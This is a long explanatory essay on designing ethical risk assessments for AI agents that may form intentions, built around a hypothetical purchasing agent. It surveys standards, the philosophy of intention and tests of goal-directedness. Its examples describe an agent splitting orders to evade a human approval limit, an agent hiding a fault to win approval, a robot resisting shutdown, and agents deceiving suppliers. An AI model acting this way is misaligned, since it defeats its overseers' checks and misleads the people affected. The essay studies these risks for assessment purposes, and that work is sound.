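# Designing ethical frameworks and risk assessments for AI systems that may develop intentional capacities

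## Why standards are being written for abilities AI systems do not yet have

An ethical risk assessment of an AI system is a structured procedure for listing the ways the system could wrong or harm someone, judging how likely and how serious each one is, and assigning measures against it. An ethical framework is the wider set of values, roles and procedures within which the assessment takes place. Engineers, philosophers and standards bodies have developed both for robots and AI since the mid-2010s. They now face the harder task of preparing for systems that do not exist yet. Many expect those systems to act with less supervision, pursue goals more persistently and perhaps form something like intentions.

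Suppose a manufacturer's directors must decide this month whether to approve an AI purchasing agent. The agent reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, compares them and places orders, and a human buyer approves anything above £1,000. The product is ordinary. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already compare prices, negotiate terms and complete purchases for real people.

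The directors can test today's agent, but the contract runs for three years, and the vendor will swap in each new AI model when it comes out. The vendor promises that next year's model will plan weeks ahead and need the buyer's approval far less often. So the directors must now approve a system that will later act with abilities nobody has been able to observe. Waiting a year would not help much, because they would then face the same question about the next model.

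### Models, agents and how they come into use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses "artificial intelligence" broadly to mean any artificial computational system that shows complex behaviour that helps to reach goals. This definition leaves open whether such a system has a mind.

An AI model is the part of an AI system that a developer trains. It is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a supplier's email, into an output, such as a reply. During training, the developer's computers process huge quantities of text and practice tasks, adjusting the numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and even experts often cannot tell what pattern a trained model has picked up. That is one reason for evaluation, in which the developer or an outside tester gives the model tasks and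 records what it does. Deployment is when somebody puts the system to real use.

An AI agent is a model with the means to act. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guidance document by three US federal agencies, defines agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions "in service of a specified goal". Typically an agent consists of at least one model plus software that equips it with tools. For the manufacturer the tools are an email account, a catalogue and a payment system. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write AI. A presidential order of September 2026 prescribes the term, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains, and it does not imply superhuman ability.)

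Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists several incidents from 2026 in which agents acted outside their limits, all during testing and before any customer had the system. It concludes that risk depends on an agent's credentials, tools and network access as well as its model.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two.

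Suppose the purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a year and gets four in every thousand wrong, at an average cost of £500 each. The expected loss from these 40 bad orders is £20,000 a year. If the agent also pays £300,000 to a fraudulent supplier about once in ten years, that adds an average of £30,000 a year, so the rare event is the larger risk. If the human buyer checks every order and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, the expected loss from bad orders drops to £2,000 a year. Without those checks it returns to £20,000, even though the model is the same, so saying that an agent "needs less approval" is a claim about risk as well as convenience.

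Ethical risk works the same way but covers more harms, including damage to people's wellbeing, rights or standing. StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices*, a summary of the British standard on the subject, points out that ethical hazards are broader than physical ones, and that most physical hazards are also ethical hazards because they cause fear and stress. The purchasing agent could do ethical harm without physically injuring anyone, for example by misleading a small supplier about a rival's bid or passing on confidential prices. Assessors can seldom put a figure in pounds on such harms, so they use rougher rankings of likelihood and severity.

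### Principles, frameworks, standards, assessments and laws

People often use these five words as if they meant the same thing. The differences decide what anyone can actually demand of the manufacturer.

| Term | What it is | For the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | A general statement of what is right | "The agent must not deceive suppliers" |
| Framework | An arrangement of principles, roles and procedures | The firm's rules on who may approve an agent, on what evidence, and who can switch it off |
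| Standard | An agreed document with requirements or guidance | A published specification of what the agent's log must record |
| Risk assessment | A procedure that someone applies to one system in one use | The firm's list of hazards for this agent, with a judgement and a measure for each |
| Law | A rule that a court or regulator can enforce | A duty to compensate a supplier whom the firm has misled |

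Principles are the easiest of the five to produce. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, refers to a survey of December 2017 that found ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI, seven of them published that year. They had much in common, such as doing no harm, avoiding bias and deception, respecting rights and keeping humans responsible. Winfield argues that standards are the next step from principles towards practice. In his view every standard embodies some principle, even a standard for toothbrushes. He reserves the term "explicit ethical standard" for one that addresses clearly stated ethical concerns and is meant to remove, reduce or at least highlight them.

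Most standards are voluntary unless a licensing authority requires them or a government makes compliance a condition of its contracts. Otherwise, a company can publish ethical principles without changing its practices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "ethics washing".

### From robot ethics to agents

The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016. Winfield calls it almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, grouped as societal, application, commercial and environmental, and advises designers on how to assess and reduce each one. Robohub's *Do no harm, don't discriminate*, a reprinted newspaper report on the guide, highlights a risk that bears directly on the manufacturer's problem, that self-learning systems could exceed their remits. A new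 edition replaced the guide in March 2023, according to Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016).

Also in April 2016, the standards arm of the IEEE, an international professional body of engineers, opened an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. More than a thousand volunteers helped write its main product, a discussion document called *Ethically Aligned Design*. Version 1 included a chapter on "future highly capable AI systems", an early attempt to prepare for systems much more capable than those of the time.

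In that chapter the IEEE committee argued that safety may be hard to add to a capable system afterwards. It compared the problem to a design decision in the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. C's designers chose this because it saved memory and made for elegant code, but it left programs open to attacks called buffer overflows, in which an attacker feeds in more data than the program has set aside room for. Decades later, buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities.

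The committee therefore wanted review boards to follow a project from its start, and developers to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. Its examples were a system dramatically outperforming expectations, rapidly improving itself, or resisting correction or shutdown by its operators (a failure of corrigibility). The committee also wanted systems to be safe even if their restraints failed. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would fail that test even if something blocked it from doing so. The committee thought designs should include monitors and restrictions, but as a backup.

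The comparison with C is a good argument for thinking early, but it makes the job look easier than it is. The designers of C had a safer alternative, and someone could have worked out the consequences of each choice on paper. Nobody knows of a comparable safe option for an agent that plans weeks ahead and picks its own methods.

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, omitted the chapter on highly capable systems. The acknowledgements attribute this to "timing reasons" and leave open the possibility of publishing it later. The First Edition sets out eight general principles, including human rights, transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse. On highly capable systems, it offers a warning about terminology, stating that machines cannot be autonomous in the sense that living beings are and do not comprehend the moral or legal rules they follow. That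 may well be right, but it does little for the directors, because a supplier can lose a contract over an agent's false statement whether or not the agent understood it.

AI companies began writing their own frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Both tie safeguards to levels of ability that the company sets in advance. These levels resemble the IEEE committee's trigger events, but the company building the system also decides whether the system has reached a given level.

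Agents for everyday office work came onto the market in 2025, and standards bodies followed. On 17 February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) places the initiative in the contest with China over the technology. NIST gave more practical reasons, saying in a passage quoted by CDO Magazine that agents "can now work autonomously for hours" and can write code, manage email and shop for goods, but that their usefulness depends on how well they interact with outside systems and internal data. The initiative will support US work in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

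In October NIST staff added ten design tenets for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's summary, the tenets call for keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and for separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. The manufacturer could apply this now by setting a spending limit in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. The limit would hold whichever model the vendor installs, but it wouldn't restrict what the agent writes to suppliers.

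### A described system in a described use

An assessor first has to say what a system is and what it is for. On his blog, Winfield assesses a fictional robot teddy bear, setting out its specification before turning to the hazards. The bear connects to the internet, for instance, and sends speech to a cloud service for recognition, so an assessor can ask who might be listening.

The manufacturer can also write a specification that lists the agent's tools, its spending limits and its goal of keeping the production line supplied, but it cannot list the means the agent will use. Next year's model might place ten orders of £900 where last year's would have placed one of £9,000, and get the parts sooner because orders under £1,000 don't need the buyer's approval. Nobody told the agent to go around the approval limit or thought to forbid it. Last year's hazard list doesn't include order-splitting,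 so the assessment adds nothing for it to the expected loss, as with any hazard the assessors failed to imagine.

The model may have split the order to avoid the approval step, or because the supplier had small lots in stock, in which case missing the approval was a side effect of a sensible purchase. The ledger looks the same either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the model is avoiding approval, lowering the limit to £500 will probably produce orders of £450.

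Years ago, experts at a series of workshops discussed a similar case, in which digital assistants could learn an owner's preferences and buy things for them. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, reports that the participants asked how anyone could keep such an assistant's actions legal and moral. They also imagined several assistants coordinating stock purchases in ways that bordered on market manipulation.

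In the same volume, the philosopher Shannon Vallor explains that if designers can work out in advance which situations a machine will meet, they can program an acceptable response to each. Otherwise, the machine needs some routine for making moral decisions itself, and she expects gaps to remain even then. Writing around 2018, Vallor also expected most AI agents to stay single-purpose machines in bounded settings for another decade or two. This was a careful forecast by someone close to the field, but it proved too slow. By February 2026, NIST was describing agents that write code, manage calendars and go shopping.

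The better case for early standards is that they settle limits, records and points of review that will still apply when a system does something nobody forecast. Similarly, the chapter on research and design methods in version 1 of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* says that when nobody fully understands how software works, engineers should predict its behaviour as far as they can, but may have to rely more on tracing and limiting the damage afterwards. If informed people misjudge what is coming, standards for future abilities may regulate things that never arrive, which could be a reason to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this view some support, suggesting that people who work in ethics and policy may tend to overestimate new technologies and to underestimate how far existing rules, such as product liability, already reach. But the same article observes that serious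 efforts to control nuclear power, cars and plastics usually came only after some damage was done. The manufacturer also cannot really wait, since it is choosing the contract, the tools and the permissions now.

Before the directors sign, they need answers to several questions. What would it mean to say that the agent split the orders to avoid approval, and could any test show that it did? How much approval can they withdraw, and on what evidence? What should an assessment contain when its list of hazards is bound to be incomplete, and how far into the future can it usefully extend? If a supplier is harmed and nobody intended it, is that an ordinary software fault or something else? The directors also need to know which changes in the model should require the agent to be reviewed again, who answers for its acts in the meantime, and whether the firm should write these rules itself or adopt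 an industry-wide standard.

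## What it means for an AI system to have intentions

Suppose the new model splits a £9,000 order into ten orders of £900, and the directors want to know whether it did so to bypass the buyer. To answer them, an assessor has to distinguish "intention" from "intentionality", a similar word that means something else in philosophy.

Philosophers say that a state has *intentionality* when it is about something. A buyer's belief that the warehouse is short of bearings is about bearings, and so is her worry about running out of them, although neither is a plan to do anything. An *intention* is the purpose for which someone chooses an action, as opposed to the action's side effects. Consciousness is distinct from both. A commuter can take her usual turning to get home while thinking about a quarrel at work, and a headache can be conscious without having any purpose. Writers on AI do not always use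 the terms this way. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) uses "intentionality" for behaviour that looks purposeful, which philosophers would discuss under "intention".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes three forms. A person can intend to do something later, act with a further intention, or do something intentionally. The purchasing agent, for example, might plan to reorder bearings in March, email a supplier to get a discount, or place an order on purpose rather than duplicate one because the connection dropped. The directors are worried about the second form, the agent's aim in splitting the order.

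An assessor can ask a human buyer why she split an order, because a person pursuing a goal is normally aware of what she is doing and why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action explains. A language model will also produce an answer if asked, but that answer is one more output of the model, and the assessor has no good reason to treat it as a report of that kind of awareness.

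### Dennett, Bratman and Searle

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should decide whether a system has beliefs and goals by seeing how well we can predict its behavior if we assume it has them. He called this taking the intentional stance. The alternatives are to predict a system from its physics or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

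An assessor who follows Dennett writes down a hypothesis about the agent's goals, such as that it aims to get parts quickly and treats approval as a delay, and uses it to predict what the agent will do in fifty new situations. She then does the same with a simpler hypothesis, such as that the agent repeats the order sizes in its examples. If the simpler hypothesis yields equally accurate predictions, she doesn't need to attribute goals to the agent.

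List objects that this makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Language models also pose a practical difficulty. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour what it believes about the food on the table. With a language model, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, we are often unsure of the goals and the beliefs at once, so the same behaviour fits many combinations. Ten small orders fit an agent that wants speed and expects approval to be slow, but they fit equally well an agent that wants to please the supplier and expects him to prefer small invoices.

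In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. I may want to do many things that I never decide to do, but once I intend to do something, I have committed myself to it. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), such a commitment steadies behaviour because the agent stops reconsidering every possible action and filters new options through the choice it has already made. For example, a buyer who has decided to change suppliers in March won't sign a two-year contract with the old one in February.

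The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in 1990 as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes how an intention works on this kind of account. The agent has to work out how to achieve what it intends, rules out other intentions that conflict with it, and tracks whether its attempts are succeeding. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

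On Bratman's account, an assessor can learn very little from a single order. She has to watch the agent over time, interrupt it halfway, offer it a tempting distraction and see whether it returns to the plan. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, built a benchmark that measures one simple form of this persistence. They asked coding agents to collect a stated number of valid items and checked independently whether the agents had finished. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks, but at 100 items they succeeded in only three of nine attempts under each condition. So an agent can be good at each step of a job and still stop before the job is done. A vendor who fixes that weakness will sell the fix as reliability, but it will also make the agent more committed to its plans.

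John Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding or real intentions. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows rules for matching symbols to produce answers that read like a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that the symbols in a computer are about something only because people read them that way, and he thought real intentionality depended on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. His critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

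If Searle is right, no record of what the purchasing agent did could show that it had a real intention. An assessor would have to look at what the system is made of, and nobody has a test for the causal powers Searle had in mind. His argument is a good reason not to infer that a system has a mind because it talks fluently about its aims, and it may matter a great deal to whether anyone can blame or wrong an AI system. But it is of little use in a risk assessment, because the buyer has lost her chance to review a £9,000 purchase whether the agent intended that or only behaved exactly as if it did.

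### A test for what an agent intended

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that an assessor can apply. An agent intended an outcome of its chosen action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action it could have chosen would make that other action just as good for the agent.

One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire. He knew about the car, but its destruction was a side effect. (The law sometimes treats near-certain side effects as intended too, which matters for liability.)

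Suppose an AI agent has to write a report on a faulty machine, which a reader will then approve or reject. Approval is worth 10 to the agent. Hiding the fault takes effort, which the agent counts as a loss of 1, and gives a 0.9 chance of approval, so hiding is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Disclosing the fault takes no effort but gives only a 0.5 chance of approval, so disclosing is worth 5. The agent therefore hides the fault. To find out why, we recalculate the value of disclosing while holding one outcome at a time fixed at what it would have been if the agent had hidden the fault.

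| Held fixed | Hiding | Disclosing | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 5 | The agent hides the fault |
| The 0.9 chance of approval | 8 | 9 | It intended approval |
| The reader's false belief that the machine is sound | 8 | 9 | It intended the false belief, as a means |
| The report being a page shorter | 8 | 5 | The shorter report was a side effect |

The false belief counts as intended because, in this example, approval depends on it. If the reader would still believe the machine was sound whatever the report contained, the agent could disclose the fault, keep its 0.9 chance and save the effort. Ward and colleagues count such means as intended, along with the final goal. In another of their examples, a robot that resists shutdown so that it can fetch coffee intends both to stay on and to fetch the coffee. Including the means is the most useful part of the definition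 for risk assessment, because the harm often comes from them.

The informal definition requires the alternative to become "just as good", but in the example disclosing came out better than hiding, at 9 against 8. The formal definition covers this case because it requires only that the alternative become at least as good. It also adds conditions, including that the set of outcomes held fixed contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, we could hold both the approval and the page length fixed, disclosing would again be worth 9, and the page length would wrongly count as an intended outcome. The set may still contain several outcomes if the agent needed all of them. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, though no one of these reasons alone would have led her to give. She intended all three outcomes, but not the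 newsletter she now receives as a side effect.

Whether an agent intentionally caused an outcome also depends on luck. Suppose an agent hides a fault in a report that will go to one of ten readers, each equally likely to get it. Nine would approve this version, and five of those nine would have approved the honest version too. On the formal definition, the agent intentionally causes the approval by hiding the fault only if the report goes to one of the other four, because the five would have approved it anyway.

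These values come from the agent's own picture of the world, which an outsider can't easily inspect in a trained AI model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural version, in which the assessor actually secures the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent behaves differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every such change and never keeps its old choice when another is equally good. Real systems meet that condition only roughly at best.

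The manufacturer could run this test on the split orders in a copy of the purchasing system that spends no real money. The assessor removes the buyer's approval step for orders of every size. If the agent now places one order of £9,000, avoiding the buyer's review was part of its reason for splitting. If it still places ten orders of £900, it probably has another reason, perhaps the supplier's stock, which the assessor can test by giving the supplier larger lots. The assessor should repeat each run many times because a language model's output varies. The test assumes that the agent behaves in the copy as it would in the real system.

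Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to two kinds of system. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then put the coin in front of it. The agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course when the coin moved, and Ward and colleagues conclude that those agents intended to get it. Training scores would not have distinguished the two kinds of agent, because an agent that runs to the end collects the coin whenever the coin is there.

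They also tried the test on GPT-4. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. The answer changed once help was guaranteed, which is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another trial, they gave GPT-4 the goal of getting the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

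A further trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. I find the first explanation more natural, but the trial can't show which is right. The same problem can arise in other tests of language models, because the assessor usually secures an outcome by adding a sentence, which may also affect the model's response in other ways. These trials were also illustrations with single exchanges, so they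 don't show how often the test misleads. Removing the approval step in the purchasing system is a cleaner intervention, at least if the agent learns of it the same way it learns of any other setting.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

The test of intention concerns one choice and one outcome. Directors about to accept three years of model updates also want to know how strongly each new model pursues goals in general. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

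Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A forecaster who assumes the mouse chooses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. A forecaster who assumes it seeks cheese somewhat unreliably gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8 and scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 on average, or −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how well the cheese's position predicts the mouse's direction, whether towards the cheese or away from it.

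The measure gave sensible results in computer experiments. MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal square while wind pushed it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they widened the goal region from one square to four, even an agent that played perfectly scored lower for the stated goal, because more ways of behaving now succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything. An assessor who tests the purchasing agent on easy purchases will have the same problem.

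The score depends heavily on which outcomes the assessor thinks to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as fully directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on its pursuit of the text it writes would be pointless. If the agent pursues something nobody is measuring, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, since the system may still have them.

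Their measure also mixes up trying with being able. A weak chess player may try as hard as a grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

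A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Blocks picked at random give 15 cm on average. Given how accurately the model can measure blocks, it should reach 17.5 cm, but it reaches 17 cm. It has gained 2 cm over the random average out of an expected 2.5 cm, so its score is 0.8. A model that measures less accurately, and so could reach only 16 cm, scores 1 if it reaches that height.

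Everitt and colleagues measured what a model could do by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. In one task, the model built the two-block tower using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings, so it had to measure each block several times to get a reliable height. In another, it arranged blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which takes reasoning but no measuring. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands. The researchers then simulated how well each model would have done if it had performed every part as well as it did when that part was tested separately.

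They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

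These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore no guide to what the manufacturer will receive next year, but the distinction between having an ability and using it will stay relevant for longer. Suppose the purchasing model could work out that small orders bypass the buyer, but doesn't make the effort. The vendor then trains it to be more thorough, and it begins to split orders without having learned any new skill. A review that looks only for new capabilities would miss the change.

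More goal-directedness is sometimes desirable, as when the manufacturer wants an agent that gets a second quote. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for partial goal-directedness, for example that it is good to make money but not by fraud. They measured only how far models pursued the goal in their instructions. A model that stops measuring early might be only weakly goal-directed, or it might be pursuing another goal that its training rewarded, such as finishing quickly.

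Researchers can look further by examining a model's internal workings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to reconstruct the grid from the numbers the model computed as it worked. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were good moves in the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing its goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid. Similarly, a purchasing agent that orders too many bearings may be pursuing its goal using a wrong stock figure.

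In the same study, the model appeared to pursue a goal that nobody had assigned. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent of the key might be a discount or a "deal closed" message.

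Probes cannot yet establish what a model is aiming at. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers at a single layer, its moves did not change, so they had to intervene at all layers at once. A probe can therefore find a map in the model without showing that the model uses it to choose its moves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be true of goal-directedness in the abstract, but the manufacturer can still compare its models. If it gives each new model the same test, with the same tasks, outcomes and baseline, it can see whether this year's model pursues those outcomes more strongly than last year's.

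### A thermostat, a chess program, a company and a character

A thermostat that switches the boiler on below 20 degrees does surprisingly well on some of these tests. If somebody keeps the room warm with a stove, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so its behaviour changes once the outcome is secure. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may cover a very broad range of systems. One could reply that only the state of the switch changes, not the thermostat's rule, so the result depends on what the assessor counts as a choice. On MacDermott's measure, the thermostat could score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, each time it chooses between on and off.

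The thermostat has no other way of achieving its supposed goal. If the boiler is disconnected, it will go on calling for heat all winter, whereas a caretaker would find an electric heater or call an engineer. We also lose nothing by describing the thermostat in terms of its design rather than its intentions. If we want to speak of a purpose, we can attribute it to the manufacturer, much as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at the level of design and asks what outcome a system's architecture is meant to cause.

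The design description is no longer practical for a chess program, because few people could predict its next move from its code. Anyone who knows the game can still predict a good deal by assuming that the program is trying to win. It represents positions that don't exist yet and compares them. It may give up its queen as a means of forcing checkmate, and it would have no reason to do so if checkmate were certain anyway. Bratman's account fits less well, because a traditional program works out its best move afresh each turn and isn't committed to a plan, even if its opponent thinks he sees one. The program can choose only chess moves, so it will never distract the other player or tamper with the clock. The purchasing agent has many more options because it can send email.

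A company has no brain, and few people think it is conscious, yet we readily say that a company intends to close a factory. Bratman's account explains why. The board passes a resolution, the finance department budgets for it, managers turn down orders that the factory could not finish in time, and the plan stays in force even after everyone who voted for it has left. Ward's test also works here. If the company would keep the factory open if it could save the same money that way, then saving money was its reason for the closure. Searle could fairly answer that all the real understanding here belongs to the people involved, which leaves AI systems in a different position. But the example shows that we can usefully attribute intentions to an organisation, and hold it to them, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

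The hardest case is a language model that plays a character. Suppose a novelist asks a model to write the part of a swindler, who announces that he will empty the reader's bank account. The swindler has an intention within the story, but the model has, at most, the aim of writing a convincing swindler. If the threats stop when the novelist says the scene is finished, that is evidence that the intention was the character's and not the model's. Better evidence can be hard to find in conversation alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a model that only talks takes no separate actions we can compare with its words. An agent with tools does take such actions. For example, it may promise a supplier confidentiality and then forward the supplier's prices.

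Once a model has tools, it matters less to the victim whether the model is playing a character. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent lies about a rival's bid, the supplier loses just as much whether the agent was instructed to act as a ruthless negotiator or became ruthless through training. The remedy differs, because the manufacturer can delete an instruction but only the developer can retrain the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. None of the experimental designs it tested could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own rather than one from outside, and it found no other experiment that had shown this. Until one does, an assessor should record the agent's instructions, repeat the test without them, and treat any behaviour that remains as a matter for the developer.

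### Capacities a standard could name

A standard can name abilities that a tester can observe, without having to define "real" intention. Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed such a scheme, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), commitment over time and coherence. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system scores 0 for purpose if it merely reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and 2 if it keeps to the goal for a short stretch. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that these traits depend on design choices such as memory, planning depth and access to tools, so a developer can reduce them. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the scheme and that systems might behave differently when tested.

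They then average the five scores, which I think is a mistake for this purpose. A system with 4 for purpose, foresight and coherence and 0 for the other two averages 2.4. So does one that scores 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The first plans very well but neither starts anything unprompted nor keeps a plan going, while the second is middling at everything, and they call for different safeguards. A standard would do better to list the capacities separately and require evidence for each. For the purchasing agent the list might look like this:

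| Capacity | What a tester could observe |
| --- | --- |
| Representing an outcome | The agent stops trying to secure a delivery once the delivery is certain |
| Foreseeing consequences | It orders early because it has worked out that a holiday will delay the parts |
| Planning through intermediate steps | It gets a rival quote in order to obtain a discount |
| Finding another route | When one supplier or one permission is unavailable, it tries something else |
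| Keeping to a plan | It resumes the same plan after an interruption or a restart |
| Revising or dropping a plan | It stops when the buyer cancels the order |
| Starting tasks unprompted | It opens negotiations that nobody asked for |
| Working through other people's beliefs | It tells a supplier something different depending on what he already knows |

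## Degrees of autonomy and how they are scored

Most of the capacities in that list take many trials to establish. The manufacturer can find out much faster which orders need the buyer's approval by checking the purchasing system's settings. Largely for this reason, many frameworks for AI agents grade autonomy rather than intention. Autonomy here means how far a system acts without human direction or approval. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) treats autonomy, decision complexity, adaptability and potential impact as "practical proxies" for abstract properties such as rationality and alignment with human goals.

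Grading autonomy also avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and "autonomy" for how far the designers meant an agent to work without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking it. An agent that has many tools but asks before every step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. The drawback of this approach is that an autonomy score doesn't explain why the directors' agent splits orders.

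### The main scales

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels now used for self-driving cars.

For AI systems that choose their own methods, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four marks of increasing agency:

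- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, or how far its actions take effect without a human in between
- goal-directedness
- long-term planning, in which decisions depend on one another over time

A search engine leaves its user to choose the queries, read the papers and write the literature review. A system that produces the review from a topic alone scores higher on these characteristics. Chan and colleagues think autonomy corresponds mainly to directness of impact. They describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but not as agents, because the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product they make. They also insist that calling a system agentic doesn't shift any responsibility from people to the system.

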